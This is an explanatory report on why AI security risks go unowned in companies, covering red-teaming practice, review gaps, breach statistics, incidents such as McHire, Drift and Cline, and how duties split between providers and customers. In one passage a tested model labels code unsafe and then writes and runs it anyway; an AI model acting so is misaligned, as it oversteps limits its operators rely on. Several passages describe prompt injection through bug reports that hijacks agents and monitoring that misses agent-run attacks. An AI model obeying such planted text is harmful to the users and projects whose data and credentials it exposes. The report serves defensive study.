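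Some managers intervened in the testing. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defending team should be allowed to win to avoid trouble later. Another tester worked on a weather prediction system, where the testers found they could pause the sensors that supplied the AI. The leaders ordered them to stop the attacks. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defending team had no way to fix it.

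Red teams were also junior and small. On one government project, there were six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in that position can't easily insist on a delay.

The study is mostly about harmful content, such as misinformation or pornography, and some of its participants were university researchers. Its findings about late testing probably apply to product security too, because a fix can delay a launch whether the tester found an offensive answer or a way to steal data. The study doesn't show how often managers interfere, and its 17 participants volunteered, so they may have had more complaints than their colleagues.

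### Review rules that fit ordinary software

Companies often require a security review when a team launches a new system, makes a major code change or takes on a new supplier. An AI component can change without any of these events. A product manager may rewrite the prompt, or a colleague may connect another folder of documents. Under rules written for code, these changes look like editing text and moving files. The model provider may also replace the version behind the interface, sometimes without anyone in the company having to do anything.

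Any of these changes can leave an earlier review out of date. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that ran agents and surveyed people working on 86 deployed agents. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break the agent's workflow. They had adjusted their prompts and tests to one model's behavior, and a more capable replacement did not always do the job better. A new version that can disrupt a feature's normal work may also respond differently to an attack.

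No interview study here counted how often a changed prompt or model went unreviewed, so the evidence for this cause is less direct than the evidence for isolation or unclear duties. But researchers have tested whether a review would catch the right problems.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined threat modelling, a common form of design review. Reviewers diagram how data moves through a system, then consider which kinds of attack could affect each part. STRIDE, a widely used Microsoft checklist, covers six kinds of attack, including tampering with data, pretending to be someone else and gaining more access than permitted.

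The researchers applied three methods to a system that reads emails from a small or medium-sized firm's customers and writes market reports for them. All three methods were meant for systems that use generative AI. The researchers compared the results with a list of ten main risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance:

| Risk | STRIDE-based method | The other two methods |
|---|---|---|
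| Prompt injection | Missed | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found |
| Corrupted data or models | Found | Found |
| Overloading the system with requests | Found | Found |
| Weaknesses in the supply chain | Missed | Missed |
| An AI with more power than it needs | Missed | Missed |
| Leaking the system prompt | Missed | Missed |
| Unsafe use of the model's output | Missed | Missed |

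None of the methods covered misinformation either, and the tenth risk did not apply to this system. The failure to cover prompt injection is the most serious gap for a system that reads email from outsiders. A reviewer using the STRIDE-based method could have completed every step and still approved the system without considering prompt injection.

Seven of the firm's developers then read a report on the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed that data could leak through cloud services. Asked what would make them use such a method, the developers said checklists, links to their existing task-tracking software and clear ownership. The study covered a single system, and the researchers relied on their own judgment to match findings to risks. Even so, the case is a warning that a review process doesn't necessarily cover AI.

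Routine testing also overlooks deliberate attacks. Mink and colleagues found that participants measured accuracy thoroughly and sometimes tried strange inputs, such as very large numbers or unusual formats. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. Such tests catch accidental failures, but an attacker chooses inputs on purpose and keeps trying until one works. Only one of the 21 participants had actively tested a model against this kind of attack.

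### AI that arrives inside approved software

Sometimes a supplier adds an AI component to software a company already uses, without anyone in the company deciding to add it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports hearing about this from Australian companies and public bodies that run energy, water and communications services. The researchers interviewed 32 people, mostly senior leaders, at 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026.

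The study mainly covered shadow AI, particularly staff using tools such as ChatGPT for reports, emails and code without approval. All but one of the organisations reported it. Participants saw no sign of unapproved agents, and the incidents they described mostly involved employees uploading internal documents. The results therefore provide little evidence about how product teams build AI features.

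One participant said vendors were "effectively turning [features] on", and another found mentions of AI in the small print of software updates. A third complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" without saying which one they use. Security teams were somewhat aware of these features but often knew few details.

An AI component can bypass security review when it arrives in an update to software the company has already approved. For example, a billing company's security team might approve a program that stores customer messages, and two years later an update lets the program send those messages to a language model. The company hasn't signed a new contract or installed a new product, so nothing prompts another review. If support staff use the program to answer customers, AI has become part of the company's service without any product team building it.

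People who trust a well-known vendor may see no need for further review. Some participants thought large vendors would protect data because their reputations depended on it. Those participants may be right about how a vendor stores data, but the vendor doesn't know which of the company's records each employee should be allowed to see.

Employees also built their own AI systems. One participant described staff who set up software that searched internal documents and passed the results to a model. The people meant to oversee AI learned of these systems only when the builders wanted to share them. A prototype can reach customers the same way if a product team likes it and the release date is close. The study reports no such case, but senior leaders would not know about prototypes that nobody had asked to share.

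### The team that could prevent the loss may not pay for it

Asking who loses money when a system fails helps explain many of these obstacles. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that security tends to fail when the people who could protect a system don't bear the loss. Even competent, well-informed people may underprotect it, because protection costs them more than it saves them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning to machine learning, arguing that attackers and defenders both weigh costs against benefits and that security proposals that ignore this may be unrealistic.

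For example, suppose a security review would delay the support assistant by a few weeks, costing the product team $100,000 in missed targets. The review would reduce the chance of an attack that costs the company $20 million from 2% to 1%.

The review cuts the company's expected loss, which is the chance of the attack multiplied by its cost, from $400,000 to $200,000. If only a tenth of any loss comes out of the product team's budget and bonuses, the team saves $20,000 on average.

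| | Whole company | Product team bearing a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss with review | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Saving from the review | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the delay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Net result | Gains $100,000 | Loses $80,000 |

Even if they agree on every number, the company should want the review and the team should want to avoid it. Better information about the risk wouldn't change the team's answer, because even a review that removed the danger entirely would save the team only $40,000, less than the delay would cost it. The team would benefit from the review only if it bore more than half of the loss, or if the delay cost it less than $20,000.

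In practice, nobody knows exactly how likely an attack is or how much a review would reduce that risk. Ten of the IBM developers said they had trouble assessing risks, partly because they lacked realistic test cases. The effects of a delay are much easier to predict, since the team knows the release date and which customers are waiting. A manager weighing a certain delay against an uncertain risk is likely to favour the release, especially if the attack might come after the manager has changed jobs.

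The company can be in the same position as the team when others share the loss. If the attack would also cost customers $10 million that they can't recover, the review saves them another $100,000 on average, but that saving doesn't appear in the company's accounts. The company would still choose this review because its own average saving of $200,000 exceeds the cost. It would refuse the same review at $250,000, although the combined saving of $300,000 would justify it.

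Several of the interviews fit this argument. In Mink and colleagues' study, only the military data scientist recalled being assigned a task that considered attacks on models, and that person's work faced attackers all the time. Another participant took privacy and security courses to reassure large clients. At IBM, developers prioritized risks that could hurt the agent's performance, put off users or break regulations. One ranked the exposure of personal data higher because clients always asked about it.

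Weak penalties give companies less reason to prioritize AI safety. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators were unlikely to single it out. The engineer said that being the safest would have made the product worse for customers.

Incentives can't explain everything, because people who have never heard of an attack aren't weighing the harm it could do. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants wanted to learn more once the interviewers had explained the danger. But this lack of awareness is connected to incentives, since participants mostly learned what their projects, courses and employers required, and hardly any of those requirements mentioned attacks on models. The interviews support the incentive argument but don't prove it, because none of the studies changed who bore the losses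 from a failure to see whether teams then behaved differently.

### When is it reasonable to skip a review?

Skipping a full review makes sense when the review would cost the whole company more than it saves. If the review costs the same $100,000 and lowers the chance of an attack by the same one percentage point, the company breaks even when an attack would cost $10 million. For a tool whose worst plausible failure would cost $500,000, the review would save only $5,000 on average. A two-hour check might still be worthwhile because it costs far less.

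These calculations treat a large loss as a simple multiple of a small one. If a $20 million loss would bankrupt a company, it should be willing to pay more than the average saving to avoid that loss. It should also count harm to customers, even when no court would make it pay for that harm.

Many agents run under conditions that limit the damage they can do. Among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 52% mainly served the company's own employees, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams told the researchers they released agents internally first because mistakes there did less harm and colleagues could watch for them. The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks in 2025, so the percentages may not describe agents in general, but the teams' reasons for releasing internally first are sound.

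An AI component is a good candidate for a light check if it meets most of these conditions:

- It reads only text that the company wrote or has checked.
- It can reach only data that all its users may already see.
- It can't send messages, change records or spend money.
- A person who understands the subject checks each result before anyone relies on it.
- Someone can undo its mistakes quickly and cheaply.

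A tool that searches published help pages and suggests an article to support staff would meet all five. The billing company's assistant fails at least the first three, because it reads customers' messages, has access to private records and can issue refunds.

Limiting an AI component to internal use isn't enough protection by itself. The misconfigured assistant that Vintz described exposed documents to the company's own staff. Human approval also offers less protection if the approver has hundreds of requests and no time to read them.

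Anyone who decides to skip a security review needs to understand the threat well enough to judge it. One of Mink and colleagues' participants worked for a company that let outsiders send inputs to its models. The participant had considered the risk of misleading inputs but dismissed it, believing that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. Access to the public interface was probably enough.

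Even a sound decision to skip needs another look when the component changes, for example if the help-page tool gains access to customer records.

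## What goes wrong when no one owns the risk?

In 2025, security researchers at IBM ran penetration tests (authorised attacks) on two proprietary agent products, then asked the developers what protection had been in place. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* reports that the developers had built some defences but had also relied on users and existing cloud systems to prevent harm that neither could prevent.

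### What the developers had assumed

One product was an assistant for fixing bugs on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. Anyone who could see a project could describe a bug there. When the project's owner put a certain tag on the description, the assistant read it, searched the code for the cause and proposed a fix. It could also run a limited set of commands on its host machine.

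The testers found that an outsider could put instructions for the assistant into a bug description. GitHub's formatting can hide text from a human reader while leaving it visible to software, so the owner might set off the attack by tagging a description that looked harmless. The testers got past the limits on commands, took control of the environment where the assistant ran, and reached stored copies of code from other projects. They did this in an isolated pre-production environment to avoid disrupting the live service.

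The developers had reasoned that a user who tags a bug is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", in effect treating a customer's click as a risk acceptance for the whole service. But the project's owner had agreed only to an analysis of a bug, and couldn't see what else the assistant would read. The owner also had no authority to accept a risk to other people's code.

The other product let users build chatbots from ready-made tools or write new tools in Python, and it ran the users' code on its own machines. Its developers thought of it as a playground and set few restrictions, expecting users to add safeguards before putting a chatbot to real use.

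That plan might have protected a chatbot's eventual customers, but it did not protect the platform, which was at risk as soon as anyone ran code on it. The testers took control of the environment and found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. They also found data from earlier sessions, so one user could have read another's. Only the platform's operator could have separated its users from each other.

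The model also provided little protection. When the testers asked for code that would give them control of the machine, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature let users run their own code without involving the model.

### Why monitoring missed the attacks

The researchers also describe developers who trusted the existing cloud infrastructure because it had already hosted other applications. The infrastructure included logging and monitoring for unusual behaviour, but the monitoring did not flag the malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside internet address.

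With an ordinary application, an attacker usually has to connect to a system that outsiders shouldn't reach, and that connection can trigger an alert. With the bug-fixing assistant, the attacker only had to post a bug description, which is normal on GitHub. The assistant then ran the commands itself. The logs would show a trusted program working on a machine it had permission to use. The researchers compare such an agent to an insider whom an outsider can control.

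The billing company's payments team would have the same difficulty with a refund triggered by prompt injection, because the support assistant would request it with valid credentials. To recognise the request as wrong, the payments team would need to know which refunds the assistant should make, and the product team is more likely to know that.

A record of the agent's own steps can show which text led to which action, but the researchers found that developers did not always keep one. Ordinary logs still recorded what the agent did to the machine, but developers rarely blocked the agent's actions as they happened, because that would have made it less effective.

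Not all of these failures come from missing ownership. The bug-fixing assistant's developers had clearly taken on the job of filtering its commands, but they made a mistake. They listed permitted commands and banned some dangerous options, but some of the permitted commands could start other commands. The assumptions about consent and later safeguards do reflect missing ownership, because they gave a duty to people who hadn't agreed to it and couldn't have carried it out.

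The paper does not identify the products or who approved their release, so they may have had a risk owner who shared the developers' assumptions. Two tests also can't show how common such weaknesses are, especially since the researchers test products regularly and don't report how many other agents they tested or how those fared.

To see whether agents had improved, the researchers examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, in February 2026. It had more defences than either of the 2025 products, including isolated environments for running tools. But much of its security still depended on the user. Its permissions applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which level took precedence, and users could weaken them by accident.

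### What IBM's breach study measured

A much larger body of evidence comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches, conducted by the research firm Ponemon Institute. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the results, reports that the study included 3,558 interviews across 16 countries and regions.

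Of these organisations, 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% in the previous year's sample. Among those with an AI incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Such controls include limiting what each role can access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Of all 602 organisations, 40% used access controls on AI models and data.

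About 126 organisations had an AI incident, and only about ten of them had proper controls. The result was similar a year earlier, when 97% lacked them (IBM, 2025).

Attackers mostly got in through the software around the model. The two most common causes in IBM (2026), at 27% each, were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud services that ran AI. Both are familiar security problems, and a company could have fixed either without knowing much about how a language model works.

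Attacks on the model itself could still be expensive. Emerging Europe puts the average cost of a breach at $5.89 million when it involves prompt injection and $4.37 million when it involves a compromised application, API or plug-in. These are estimates from interviews, not figures from the companies' accounts.

IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors. If that holds more widely, a company can't avoid the problem just by buying its AI from someone else. IBM concludes that security depends more on how companies manage AI once it is running. IBM has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells products for managing access and data security, but the penetration tests also support it.

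### Why the 92% can't show a cause

It is tempting to read the 92% as proof that missing controls led to the incidents. But everyone in the study had suffered a breach, and the figure has little meaning without knowing how many similar companies lacked controls and had no incident. Here are two imaginary groups of 10,000 companies:

| | Controls make no difference | Controls make a large difference |
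|---|---|---|
| Companies without controls | 9,200 | 5,000 |
| Companies with controls | 800 | 5,000 |
| Chance of an AI incident without controls | 1% | 1.84% |
| Chance of an AI incident with controls | 1% | 0.16% |
| Incidents at companies without controls | 92 | 92 |
| Incidents at companies with controls | 8 | 8 |

A researcher who studied only the companies with incidents would find that 92% lacked controls in each group, even though the controls are useless in one group and cut the risk by more than 90% in the other.

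The 40% figure might supply the missing comparison. If "using" access controls meant the same thing as having "proper" ones, then nearly half of the organisations without an AI incident had controls, compared with 8% of those with one. That would be a large difference and some reason to think that controls help.

However, the two figures may not measure the same thing. A company that has just had an AI incident is likely to judge its controls harshly, while one that had another kind of breach may count even a basic login page as a control. The organisations without an AI incident had all had some other breach, so they don't represent companies that avoided breaches altogether. Companies with good controls may also have bigger security budgets or use AI less, and either could explain some of the gap.

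Even a firm link between controls and incidents would not show whether incidents are more likely when no one owns the risk. A company can have a named risk owner who decides that access controls can wait. Another may have good controls because its cloud service turns them on by default, even though no one at the company is responsible for them.

The study's closest measure of ownership is a new question on whether governance and security teams coordinate their work. Only 19% of organisations reported that they did. IBM's report, as quoted in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), says this "could lead to blind spots", which is only a reasonable guess. Respondents could choose several answers, and Emerging Europe points out that not choosing this one doesn't prove the teams worked separately.

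Ponemon also did not select organisations at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and it believes the sample leans towards companies with more mature security programmes. Its figures are good evidence that companies with AI incidents usually had basic weaknesses. To show that missing ownership causes breaches, researchers would have to record who owned each AI component before any breach, then follow companies with and without such owners and compare how often they were breached.

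### A test account that nobody removed

Individual incidents can show details that a survey leaves out, such as who ran each part of a system and how long a known weakness went unfixed. An incident points to an ownership failure if nobody was assigned the work that would have prevented it, or if two parties each left that work to the other. If someone was assigned the work and did it badly, clear ownership might not have prevented the incident. The companies involved wrote much of the evidence themselves, when they had customers to reassure and possible lawsuits to consider.

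Most McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a website built by Paradox.ai, where a chatbot called Olivia collects contact details and preferred shifts. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining it. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their account on ian.sh, reports that they tried prompt injection on Olivia and failed, apparently because the bot could only choose from preset replies.

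They got in through a login page for Paradox.ai staff, using "123456" as both the username and the password. The account belonged to a test restaurant. They then found that they could see other applicants' records by changing a number in a request, which gave them access to the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

The data of 64 million people was exposed, but there is no evidence that anyone stole it. Paradox.ai said in a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) that the researchers had viewed five chats containing candidates' information and that no other outsider had used the account. Before the researchers did, nobody had logged into the account since 2019, and the company admitted that it "should have been decommissioned".

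Failing to check who was asking for a record is an ordinary programming mistake. Teams with clear owners make it too, and testers often look for it. Paradox.ai had annual penetration tests, but Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* reports that the company admitted none of them had found the problem.

The forgotten account looks more like an ownership failure. Nobody removed an unused administrator's account for about six years. Paradox.ai told Krebs on Security that, at the time of a 2019 security audit, it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards. The company has not said who created the account, but if a contractor did, it may have been outside those standards from the start.

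Carroll and Curry also had trouble reporting what they had found, because Paradox.ai had published no contact for security reports. They emailed people there more or less at random. But McDonald's replied 38 minutes after their report, the login stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed a full fix the next evening. Both companies evidently had people who could deal with the problem once they heard about it.

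Paradox.ai and McDonald's publicly agreed that Paradox.ai was at fault. AI Magazine (2025) quotes Paradox.ai's chief legal officer as saying "We own this", while McDonald's blamed an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider". In these statements, neither company said whether anyone at McDonald's was responsible for checking its supplier's accounts. Adam Pilton, an adviser at Heimdal, told Communications of the ACM that customers and vendors typically share responsibility for checking default passwords, and that failures often occur when each assumes the other will do it. He was describing a common pattern, and neither company has said it happened here.

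### A chatbot that held keys to its customers' data

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. The sales software firm Salesloft bought Drift's maker in 2024, according to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. For each connection, Drift's systems held an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password.

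After the tokens were misused, Salesloft hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and published the findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruder then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Investigators later learned that the intruder had also taken tokens for other services and read email in a very small number of Google accounts.

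Drift was valuable to the intruder because it had access to so many companies' records. Nobody needed to trick the chatbot's model, and a review limited to what the chatbot might say would have missed the danger posed by that access.

The division of work is fairly clear. Salesloft ran Drift and stored the tokens, and each customer approved its own connection. Salesforce hosted the records. Larsen and colleagues found that the thefts did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

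There are signs that no one owned the risk on the customers' side. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that by connecting Drift, customers made their Salesforce data depend on the security of Salesloft's cloud. Most of them probably "just saw Drift as an approved app". But the connection stays open after an app is approved, so somebody has to watch it. Salesloft later published the internet addresses that Drift normally used and told customers to treat any other address as suspect. A customer already monitoring the connection for unfamiliar addresses might have noticed the theft while it was happening, though perhaps too late to stop it.

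SpecterOps was inferring what customers thought, and some customers may have had an owner who reviewed the connection and reasonably accepted the risk. Customers could limit what Drift could read, but they had no way to inspect how Salesloft protected its code.

Salesloft's published repairs suggest ordinary weaknesses. The company replaced secrets it found in code, stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub, improved its logs and reduced people's privileges. Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, about five months before Salesloft brought Mandiant in. Intruders can also go unnoticed for a long time at companies with a capable security team and clear duties. In IBM's study, the average time to identify and contain a breach was 247 days.

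The published findings don't show whether the breach happened because nobody at Salesloft took charge of Drift's security after buying it. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. The final summary adds that the intruder used personal access tokens but doesn't explain where they came from.

### A warning that waited 39 days

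The best-documented case from 2026 involves Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. The attacker got in through an AI bot that sorted incoming bug reports. The bot was not part of the product, but it could affect customers because it shared storage with the system that released the product.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives a detailed chronology:

- **21 December 2025:** Cline set up the bot, which used Anthropic's Claude. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report for it to read, and the bot could run commands.
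- **1 January 2026:** Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reported that a prompt injection in a bug report could lead to the theft of the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.
- **9 February:** Khan published the weakness because Cline had not dealt with his report. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials.
- **17 February:** Someone used a credential that Cline had failed to cancel to publish an altered version of its command-line program. It stayed available for about eight hours.

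The altered version installed OpenClaw on users' computers without their permission. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data, so the harm was small. But Cline understated the risk when it described OpenClaw as posing none. The IBM researchers found that OpenClaw usually runs with the same privileges as the user.

The 39-day wait after Khan's report is the clearest ownership failure in any of these incidents. Cline had people who could solve the problem, since they removed the bot within half an hour of Khan's publication. The company has since begun to set up a formal process for handling such reports, with deadlines and active monitoring of its security mailbox. This suggests that no one was clearly responsible for reading them before.

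Cline's failure to cancel the right credential was an ordinary mistake that a named owner could also have made. The person with the task deleted the wrong credential, then checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but the page omitted the exposed one. Cline now tests whether the credential itself still works, which would have caught the error no matter who was in charge.

The original decision is harder to classify. Cline now says that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting those strangers run commands. Whoever set up the bot may not have known this, like the developers in the interview studies who had never considered attacks on their models. Or a reviewer may have approved the bot because its permissions looked narrow, since it could read the code but not change it. The danger came from the storage the bot shared with the release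 system, and a reviewer who looked only at the bot could have missed that. Cline hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the bot before it went live.

The companies' statements sometimes provide even less information. In 2026 attackers misused an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Security Boulevard's *Meta AI Support Data Breach Affects Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) explains that the tool did not check whether an email address belonged to the account, so attackers could obtain links to reset other people's passwords. The Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected and dates the start to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered the problem. The true number may be lower because some of those users may have reset their own passwords, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

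Meta's lawyer wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" (quoted in Devitt, 2026, *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts*). Meta blamed a bug in separate code that was supposed to verify the email address, according to The Executive Brief's *Meta says a bug in its AI chatbot helped hijack 20,225 Instagram*. If so, the tool relied on a check that did not work. A programmer may have made an error in code that had a clear owner, or each team may have assumed that the other had tested the two parts together. Someone in charge of the whole recovery process would have had good reason to test it with the wrong email address, but Meta hasn't said whether anyone had that job.

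## How are duties split between the model's provider and the company that ships the product?

AI providers publish documents that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. Most follow the shared responsibility model from cloud computing. Cloud companies adopted it because, when businesses began renting computers, neither side was sure who was responsible for a breach. Under the model, the cloud company secures the buildings, machines and basic software it runs, and customers secure what they put there, including data, user accounts and settings.

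The customer's share of the security duties depends on what it rents. With infrastructure as a service, it rents machines and runs its own software on them. With platform as a service, the supplier also runs the tools for building software. With software as a service, the supplier runs the finished program. The three ways to embed a model roughly fit these categories. A company that runs a downloaded model on rented machines is using infrastructure as a service, a hosted model is a platform service, and bought software with an AI feature is usually software as a service. Microsoft's general principle is that whoever performs a task is usually responsible for securing it.

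### How suppliers apply the model to AI

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer is the model and the machines that run it. The application layer is the software that builds prompts and connects data and tools. The usage layer covers who may use the system and with what data. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a customer that builds on a hosted model is responsible for the prompts, the plug-in settings and the application's safety systems. If the customer buys Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for all of these. In both cases the customer controls access, looks after its data, trains its users and has someone review the output.

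Even with Copilot, the customer can have a lot to do. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but companies often share files too widely. In their presentation *Secure and Govern AI and Agents with Microsoft Agent 365*, Ke and Jahnke (2026), two Microsoft employees, advise customers to find sites where too many people can see sensitive content, hide them from Copilot and then correct the permissions. Even if Microsoft had done everything it promised, a customer that skips this work could have a leak like the one Vintz described, where an internal assistant exposed strategy documents to staff.

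Amazon Web Services (AWS) had not published a shared responsibility model specifically for AI by May 2026, according to CoSAI. It applies its general cloud model instead. For Bedrock, which gives customers access to hosted models, AWS responds to incidents in the service itself, and customers respond to incidents on their own side. AWS's *Data protection* also makes customers responsible for controlling their content and configuring the service securely.

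AWS's scoping matrix helps customers work out how much responsibility for security they have taken on. It has five levels, from an employee using a public chatbot to a company training its own model. At the first two levels, AWS tells customers to assess the supplier's risks and defences. From the third level, where a company builds its own application on someone else's model, it should also analyse the threats to its own system. It should also check the terms of both the model's host and its developer, since these may be different companies. AWS has since added a separate matrix for agents, with four levels of autonomy.

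The Cloud Security Alliance proposed a shared responsibility model for generative AI in 2023. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is more detailed, with 243 controls in 18 areas. The matrix divides suppliers into cloud providers, model providers, application providers and companies whose software coordinates models and tools. A customer can use it to see which supplier should have a particular control in place, though the Alliance can't make any of them adopt it.

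CoSAI divides responsibility for the prompt among several parties. The model provider is responsible for built-in safety instructions in every arrangement, and the customer is responsible for what its users type. On a platform service, the customer is also responsible for the system prompt, while responsibility for retrieved documents is shared. In bought software, the application's developer is responsible for both the system prompt and retrieved documents.

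These schemes sometimes conflict. If the billing company builds its support assistant on an agent platform, CoSAI makes the platform's provider responsible for the prompts used to plan the agent's steps and call its tools, but Microsoft leaves prompt engineering on a platform service to the customer. CoSAI also marks several duties as "shared" without dividing them further, despite its rule of one accountable party for each component. Published charts don't settle such cases, so a company has to agree on the details with its supplier.

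### Which duties fall between the two sides

The table draws on the suppliers' documents and the incidents described earlier. "The company" means the deploying company. The last column marks duties that either side could easily leave to the other. These marks are a judgement based on the same sources, since nobody has counted how often each duty goes undone.

| Duty | Hosted model | Downloaded model | Bought software | Easily left to the other side? |
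|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Model provider | Model provider, plus the company if it retrains the model | Vendor or its model provider | **Yes:** making the model resist prompt injection |
| Hosting | Model or cloud provider | The company | Vendor | No |
| Access | The company | The company | Vendor builds the controls, the company sets them | **Yes:** old accounts and stored keys |
| Data | The company | The company | Vendor protects stored data, the company decides what to connect | **Yes:** limiting what the feature can read |
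| Prompts | The company | The company | Vendor | **Yes:** prompts supplied by an agent platform |
| Tools | The company | The company | Vendor builds them, the company chooses which to allow | **Yes:** limiting what each tool can do |
| Output handling | The company, with some filtering by the provider | The company | Vendor filters, the company reviews | **Yes:** checking output before another system acts on it |
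| Monitoring | Provider watches its service, the company watches its feature | The company | Vendor watches the software, the company watches its own records | **Yes:** recognising misuse that looks like normal traffic |

AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares this to SQL injection, where Amazon supplies a secure database and customers have to write applications that don't let strangers run commands on it.

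The comparison is weak in the most important respect because a language model, as David C explained, can't keep commands separate from data as a database can. Some of AWS's advice, such as removing special characters and using parameterised queries, comes from ordinary software security and can't stop an attacker who writes in plain English. Customers therefore can't fully perform the duty AWS has given them, although they can limit the damage by giving applications only the access they need, as AWS recommends, and can catch some attacks with a filter it sells.

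Some suppliers also reject reports of such problems. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, whose author's company looks for flaws in AI products, says that vendors "almost universally" told the company's researchers that the problems were not the vendors' responsibility. The vendors accepted responsibility for the model but treated prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error as out of scope. The article names no vendors and doesn't count the reports, so it can't show how common this response is. It does show how a flaw can go unfixed when the supplier takes responsibility for less than the customer expects.

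CoSAI describes how, after an attack, the model provider blames the customer's configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. To prevent this, CoSAI divides responsibility for a prompt injection incident by what each party could have done. It assigns duties to the application developer and the deploying company, and it also holds the model provider accountable for how susceptible the model is to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate so that an attack on one can't spread to another.

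This is more useful than asking who was at fault overall, because several defences can fail in the same attack. It also gives the billing company something to request before signing a contract. CoSAI suggests asking model providers for adversarial test results and a list of software components, and asking agent suppliers for documentation of how a person can stop the agent.

Customers may find it hard to check a supplier's defences themselves. Microsoft says its product terms bar customers from intentionally bypassing Copilot's safety filters or trying to manipulate its built-in prompts. The rule is a reasonable guard against abuse, but it also bars the methods a tester would use to check the defences. A customer would need Microsoft's permission to run such tests, or would have to rely on Microsoft's own.

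According to ISACA, a company that builds on someone else's model must follow the provider's terms and make sure its own customers do too. The company might therefore lose access to the model because of what one of its users typed, even if it never saw the message.

### The case for putting more on the provider

Model providers know how they trained their models and can change them. When a provider makes a model harder to manipulate, every product that uses the model benefits, while a deploying company can improve only its own products. A small software company may also have no one who can test a model as thoroughly as its provider can.

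A survey of 272 experts supports giving providers more responsibility, at least for the dangers of AI as a whole. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT's AI Risk Initiative, surveyed them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, they rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results.

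Developers of general-purpose models had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users never had more than a moderate rating. People affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and the users the most vulnerable. One expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues compared AI to social media, where individuals share misinformation but the platforms are "the best point of intervention".

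The results are less useful for deciding who should secure a support assistant, because the 24 risks included weapons, unemployment and the concentration of power as well as AI security vulnerabilities. Saeri and colleagues argue that deploying companies would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. That makes sense for a model that helps someone build a weapon, but it doesn't apply to a refund tool with no spending limit, because only the billing company can change that tool.

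The rating also combined whether a group ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how much it contributes to the harm. A model developer could earn a 5 mainly for its expertise. A company dividing up security work needs to know which of the three the experts had in mind, because a party can have the expertise to fix a problem but lack the access.

Saeri and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on providers' goodwill. A developer that slows down to improve safety loses business, while most of the benefit goes to others. The whole company has the same incentive problem as the product team that saves little by preventing a loss it wouldn't pay for.

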